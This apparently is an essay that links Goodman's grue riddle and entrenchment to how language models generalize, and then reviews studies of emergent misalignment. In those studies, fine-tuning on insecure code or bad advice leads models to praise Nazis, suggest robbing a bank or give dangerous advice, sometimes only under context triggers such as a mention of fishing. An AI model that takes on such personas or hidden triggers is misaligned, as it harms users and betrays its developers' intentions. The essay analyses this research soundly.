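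The questions replaced familiar categories with invented ones such as "wumpus", so the models had no record of projections about them. All the models did well when one hypothesis was missing from a system with a single level of categories. With several hypotheses missing and two levels, most models' accuracy fell from over 80% to below 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o3, which reason at length before answering, did considerably better. In shallow systems their hypotheses nearly always explained the observations, but they found the simplest set less often, and the gap between these two rates grew with the number of levels. Models sometimes repeated an observation as its own explanation. These failures may reflect the difficulty of searching for a simpler set rather than the lack of a preference for simplicity, and newer models may avoid them. Eight worked examples from systems of the same depth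 improved the answers in the deeper systems.

No published experiment appears to give a language model observations that fit both "green" and "grue" and test which it projects. Asking a model about "grue" directly would mainly test what it has learned about Goodman, because philosophers have written so much about the example. A better test would use unfamiliar predicates that switch from one property to another at some date or threshold, and would vary how often related predicates appeared in the model's training data.

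### How close is this to entrenchment?

Goodman measured a predicate's entrenchment by how often it had been projected, not how often the word occurred. "The" is among the most frequent words in English, yet RoBERTa-base usually generalized from the form of the main verb instead, so word frequency alone can't explain the preference. Pretraining gives a feature influence when that feature helps the network predict hidden words, which is closer to counting projections. But it also penalizes wrong predictions, so the result resembles Dorst's record of success more than Goodman's measure.

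Text also contains explicit projections, and models can distinguish them from reports about particular cases. In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) took an experiment first done with children and repeated it on models that process both pictures and text. They told a model that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" have an invented property, then asked whether the bear in a picture has it. Only two of the ten models passed preliminary tests of recognizing the animals and understanding "all" and "some". Like the children, both extended the property most readily after "all bears", less readily after "bears", and least after "some bears". The word "bears" occurs in all three statements, so its frequency cannot account for the difference.

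Goodman distinguishes lawlike generalizations from accidental ones, such as that all the men in a room are third sons. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, test language models on a similar distinction, between "tigers are striped", which is true because of what tigers are, and "cars have radios", which is true only as a matter of statistics. All the models were sensitive to how common a property is. When the properties were equally common, the earlier models struggled to tell the two kinds of statement apart, but GPT-4 succeeded.

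Goodman also let a predicate inherit entrenchment from a parent or from another predicate true of the same things. Something similar happens in language models. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) starts by assuming that a model learns each context at a rate proportional to how often it occurs, but notes that real text departs from this. When a rare context resembles common ones, the model can use the same mechanism for all of them and predict the rare one accurately. In Goodman's theory, a new synonym for "green" is entrenched at once, but inheritance in a language model depends on shared mechanisms, so the model would first have to learn from a definition or from examples that the words are related.

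The closest match is with overhypotheses about what kind of regularity to expect. In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) gave five small models lists of four words from one category, such as birds. The models raised the probability of other words from that category, though such a list fits any number of other categories, including arbitrary ones such as words whose second letter is a vowel. Lepori and colleagues averaged the vectors that represent the four words and looked for a transformation of that average to predict how the list changed the model's internal state.

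A single linear transformation, fitted to other categories, also worked for a category left out of the fitting. It stretched some directions more than others, including one that separated food from tools. A rotation, which cannot stretch anything, did much worse, and a more flexible transformation that could adapt to each list did no better. The models had apparently learned which features words in a list tend to share, and reused that knowledge for new lists. The transformation also improved predictions of the models' answers in three of the five cases. But the account covers only combinations of features that the model already represents, and Lepori and colleagues say it doesn't explain how a learner could form a truly new concept.

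The variety of past tasks matters too. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes transformers that treat a new task either as a repeat of one they were trained on or as a new member of the family those tasks came from. Their approach depends on the diversity of the tasks and the amount of training. Treating the task as a new member of the family resembles Goodman's reasoning from the emptied bags of marbles to the next bag.

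Goodman uses entrenchment only to choose between hypotheses that the evidence has not contradicted, so a single counterexample eliminates even the best entrenched one. In neural networks, past training can compete with the evidence, and the resulting preferences can survive many counterexamples. The RoBERTa models with a million words of pretraining often kept to the surface rule even when it failed in 1% of the training sentences. A learner could reasonably attribute so few failures to mislabelling, but that explanation is less plausible for text-davinci-002. When implication gave the wrong label for half the examples in the prompt and shared words gave the right label for all of them, the model followed shared words only 51.9% of the time.

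### What chose before the text?

This may seem only to move the riddle to pretraining. Many rival functions predict the pretraining text equally well, so some bias that existed before the network had any record of training must have determined which one it learned.

That earlier bias has measurable effects. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes experiments in which Steinert-Threlkeld taught verb meanings to simple networks that had never been trained on text. The networks learned "know" and "be certain" more accurately than two invented verbs whose meanings break a pattern found across languages. One possible explanation is that languages tend to keep meanings that are easy to learn. If so, the vocabulary in pretraining text already partly fits an untrained network's bias, which would make that vocabulary easier to entrench.

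But a model's earlier bias doesn't determine its later one. RoBERTa models favoured surface features after a little pretraining and moved towards grammatical features with more. *Injecting structural hints* (2023) uses this flexibility to set the inductive bias experimentally, by choosing what the network learns first. It pretrains transformers on artificial languages, each with a single structural principle, then trains them on English, Japanese or Basque and measures how well they learn. Earlier training therefore only partly answers the selection question, but researchers can continue the explanation back to the architecture and the starting weights. Goodman could not do this for human speakers, whose first projections left no record, and his theory takes a history of projection as given.

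The objection is much stronger against the justification question. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that solved problems cannot by themselves justify a bias, and their proof applies to a trillion words as much as to twenty puzzles. The vocabulary in the training text may also be a poor guide to nature. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that many ordinary words might need grue-like definitions in terms of whatever is fundamental to reality. A model that favours the predicates people use would then share those people's mistakes.

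Even so, text records more than which words people projected. It includes the mineralogy that explains why emeralds are green, along with accounts of predicates that failed and what replaced them. A model's prediction that emeralds will be green after T is better justified if it is based on chromium and vanadium continuing to absorb the same light than if it is based on how often "green" follows "emeralds are". Models of both kinds would give the same answer about an ordinary emerald, but they could differ about one that a jeweller had heated or irradiated, or about a mineral that few people have described.

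## Fine-tuning on narrow bad advice: how broad a lesson is learned

Suppose engineers fine-tune a chat model on conversations in which it gives bad medical advice. It could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or to behave badly in general. Both lessons fit every fine-tuning example, but they lead to different answers when someone asks about cooking or politics.

Jan Betley and colleagues first tested such a case in 2025, using computer code instead of medicine. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python programs, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't mention the flaw. Afterwards the model also misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, false answers to factual questions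 and dangerous medical advice among the results. Researchers call a model *misaligned* if it acts against human values or its developers' intentions, and they call misalignment that spreads beyond a narrow training set *emergent misalignment*.

The experiment had two controls. One training set paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course. Neither control led to broad misbehaviour on the original test questions. Since the second control used the same insecure answers, the code alone could not explain the broad misbehaviour.

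A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues had picked the eight because they showed interesting behaviour, so the 6% figure is the better guide to how far the lesson spread. Most answers to both sets were still acceptable, so the model had learned a tendency to misbehave rather than a rule it always followed.

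People had expected a model trained to produce insecure code to learn only that narrow lesson. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, suggest that the broader effect is surprising because we describe the training task in one set of terms ("producing insecure code") and its effect in another ("being generally evil"). They found the same effect after training on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including law, health and car maintenance. GPT-4o, after training on bad advice about cars, suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Training on correct advice in the same subjects did not have this effect.

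### What settles the breadth

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on insecure code and on bad advice about subjects such as medicine and finance. In most cases, the better a model fitted its training examples, the worse it behaved on unrelated questions. Misalignment rose roughly in line with the fall in the logarithm of the training loss.

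A model might be able to learn the narrow task equally well without the broad misbehaviour if training took a different path. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained one model on risky financial advice while varying the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, while others raised and lowered it repeatedly, which can move a network from one low region of the loss to another. They looked for a run that had both a lower training loss and better behaviour elsewhere than some other run. On 24 test questions, the largest such advantage was 16 or 17 points out of 100, but it shrank as they added questions, so it was probably noise. None of the 29 schedules reported in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* led to a narrower lesson at a similar loss.

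This search covered one model and one training set, so it doesn't rule out a narrower solution. Anna Soligo and colleagues had compared broad and narrow solutions earlier in 2026. According to the summary in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), they argued that models learn the broad solution because the optimizer can reach it more easily. The explanation of why networks learn to add instead of memorizing is similar, though in that case the easier solution was the one people wanted.

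Zhang and colleagues also recorded the internal activity that each test question produced before fine-tuning. A simple statistical model using only this activity could explain 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless the answers were after fine-tuning. When the language model already represented a question much like the training prompts, its representations of them also changed in more similar ways during training. The model's state before fine-tuning therefore helps determine where misbehaviour will appear, although different training sets produced different patterns of misbehaviour from the same starting model. These predictions compare questions within a fine-tuned model, so they do not explain why it learned a broad lesson.

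Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for why the lesson is so broad. They found a direction in GPT-4o's internal activity that was most active on speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. They propose that a model learns many characters, or *personas*, during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious persona, because such a character would probably give that advice. The model would then show that persona's other habits too.

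Nadaf tested whether a Qwen model with 14 billion weights has such a structure before fine-tuning. The model read the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of them as cautious. The difference in its internal activity pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects, including code. When Nadaf removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions left them at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model raised misaligned answers from zero to as much as 45.4%. However, the model without these directions also stopped giving the bad advice in its training set, so the intervention prevented the narrow lesson as well as the broad one.

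The timing of misalignment during training provides some evidence that a model can learn the narrow lesson without the broad one. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) saved copies of their models at regular points during training on insecure code. In the runs that ended in broad misalignment, the last copy without broad misalignment had already acquired 93% of the coding skill on average. Stopping there would produce a model that had learned something close to the narrow lesson. This is compatible with the failed search for better schedules, because a run that stops early will usually have a higher training loss. With bad medical advice, misalignment appeared much sooner, and they could not avoid it while keeping 90% of the trained skill. Their test questions about harm and safety were also closer to medicine than to code.

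### Is the effect robust?

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Emergent Mirage* that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied. They fine-tuned a Qwen model alternately on risky and sound financial advice. The risky advice produced broad misalignment, as others had found. About 40 examples of sound advice then seemed to remove it, and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the two kinds of answers similar in length, the model misbehaved again after the second round of risky advice.

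Response length therefore explains much of the apparently quick and lasting cure, but not the original misalignment. It is still a serious warning about such experiments, because the researchers meant to vary the quality of the advice but also varied the length of the responses, much as the photographs in the old fable about tanks also differed in the weather.

Measured rates of misalignment also depend on how answers are scored. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different cut-offs, and the share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a model on two odd but harmless datasets. About 5.9% of its coherent answers were misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art, and about 4.5% after training on text about bodily waste. A rate of a few per cent after training on bad advice may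 therefore partly reflect how unusual the training data were.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether mixing harmless examples into the training set prevents the effect. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) traces much of this disagreement to the test questions. The standard questions are short, and longer prompts substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment in both sizes of Qwen model tested.

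Replications with insecure code have had mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of their 12 open models showed it with both seeds, and those two each had more than 200 billion weights. In Nadaf's much smaller model, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned in the insecure-code runs and 4.5% to 8.0% in the educational control, so the difference Betley and colleagues found was missing or reversed.

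The broadest comparison so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who fine-tuned eight open models on 13 training sets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 test items, excluding items on the same subject as the training set. Controls trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed. Models trained on insecure code scored an average of 0.00 on the original eight questions, although the training did increase discrimination. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible behaviour, the average shift over all the training sets was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. They found no clear relation between the shift and model size. They used only one seed for each combination, so some of the differences between models could be due to chance.

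The matched controls are good evidence that narrow bad advice can teach some models a broad lesson, but the evidence does not support the claim that language models generally learn this way. In open models, insecure code, the original example, is among the weaker ways to produce the effect.

### Lessons that depend on the training context

A model can also learn to misbehave only when a prompt resembles its training examples. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip".

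They obtained larger effects by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With up to 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. After training on insecure code alone, further training on 10,000 helpful conversations reduced the rate with the Python format to 0.41%.

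The educational control also had a hidden effect of this kind. GPT-4.1 models trained on it behaved well on the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect, so the original control result that Betley and colleagues obtained with that model still stands.

For bad medical advice, it helps to separate the subject a prompt mentions from what the user requests. Someone may mention a medical problem and then ask how to make money. Three lessons then differ as follows:

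| Lesson | Request for medical advice | Medical remark, other request | No medical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | bad | good | good |
| Conditional on context | bad | bad | good |
| Broad | bad | bad | bad |

Training data made up only of bad medical advice has examples for just the first column, so it fits all three lessons. Adding harmless conversations about other topics puts good answers in the last column, which count against the broad lesson but don't distinguish between the other two.

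In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) filled in the middle column. They took sentences describing users' situations from the fine-tuning prompts and attached them to ordinary requests with good answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from a Qwen model with seven billion weights.

| Training data | Request for medical advice | Medical remark, other question | Other question alone |
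|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | 98.3% | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| With harmless conversations | 98.8% | 58.2% | 5.6% |
| With half of those replaced by copies that include a situation | 98.6% | 12.8% | 6.0% |

The results follow the table of lessons quite closely. Harmless conversations mostly removed the broad lesson and left the conditional one. The added sentences then removed most of the conditional lesson. The final model is close to the narrow lesson that Zhang and colleagues could not reach by changing the learning rate. Results for security and legal advice were similar. Mai and Kaczér describe the conditional lesson as a spurious correlation, like the one between the red pixel and the animal in the photographs.

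The conditional lesson has the form of grue. For the model trained on recipes, a hint of fish or the sea replaces the date T. Good answers to the standard questions fit both "this model behaves well" and "this model behaves well unless the sea comes up". *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) uses Goodman's riddle to make this point about AI tests in general. Unlike Goodman's observers, who have to wait for T, a tester can try a prompt about fishing today, but only if they think of it.

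### Which lesson is the grue-like one?

The narrow lesson also has a switch, since it requires bad answers about medicine and good answers about everything else. But by Goodman's argument, we can move the switch to the broad lesson by changing the vocabulary. We can call an answer "gad" if it is about medicine and bad, or about something else and good, and "bood" if it is about medicine and good, or about something else and bad. The narrow lesson then becomes "give gad answers", while the broad one becomes "give gad answers about medicine and bood answers about everything else". We therefore cannot tell from the form of the lessons which one is grue-like.

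The narrow lesson does not look gerrymandered to a programmer, because the line between code and other subjects is natural. People divide work, training and expertise by subject, and a change to one part of a well-designed program doesn't affect the others. If the boundary had depended on whether the seventh letter of the question was a vowel, hardly anyone would have expected a model to learn it. A conditional rule seems odd to us only when its boundary seems odd, and we judge that largely by which predicates we have projected before.

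However, "malicious" and "reckless" are well-entrenched predicates too. People who learn that a mechanic secretly sabotaged a customer's brakes will not trust that mechanic with their money either. Someone who described the first training set as "the work of an assistant that betrays its users" might have predicted the broad lesson. Goodman's rules would probably not favor either description, since neither set of predicates is much better entrenched than the other. The explorer who meets the first bird on an island of flightless animals faces a similar problem.

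Human entrenchment therefore leaves the choice open, and the network's own inductive biases have to settle it. If pretraining acts as a kind of entrenchment, it is easy to see why a model would learn the broad lesson. Writers who are reckless in one paragraph are often reckless in the next, so predicates that describe the author are constantly useful for predicting text. Pretraining data presumably contains far fewer authors who are careful about everything except medicine, so for such a model the narrow lesson would be the grue-like one. The persona experiments fit this account, though Nadaf's model had already been trained as an assistant, so the structure could have come from that stage instead.

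The model has the predicates that people use, but it seems to rank them differently. It can learn the conditional and narrow lessons when the data favour them, so it must be able to distinguish medicine from other subjects. The image classifiers differed more from people, because they projected patterns that people cannot see.

Some of the boundaries are stranger. When Mai and Kaczér took the added sentences from everyday conversations instead of medical prompts, misaligned answers after a medical remark still fell to 22.3%. The model's condition apparently included something like "the user begins by describing a situation" as well as "medical". Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to take on Hitler's persona when instructed to adopt an unexpected character in role-play. In some of the resulting models, an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought out the persona.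 These models seem to have relied partly on the wording of the instruction, where a person would go by its meaning.

The broad lesson also differs from a projection in Goodman's sense because earlier counterexamples don't rule it out. Developers had trained GPT-4o on many good answers before fine-tuning, and for Goodman any one of those would rule out "the assistant behaves badly everywhere". Fine-tuning measures the loss only on the new examples, so the old ones affect the result only through the weights they helped to shape. When engineers mix good answers back into the training set, those answers contribute to the loss directly, and most of the broad misbehaviour disappears.

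Entrenchment through pretraining cannot fully explain how broadly these models generalize. Language models learn from broadly similar text, yet the same 13 training sets changed Ministral-3-14B a great deal and Qwen3.8-27B hardly at all. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method, which adjusts only some parts of a network, may have covered too little of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture. They also point out that the persona account and its competitors are each based on different models, data and training methods, so nobody has yet tested them against one another.
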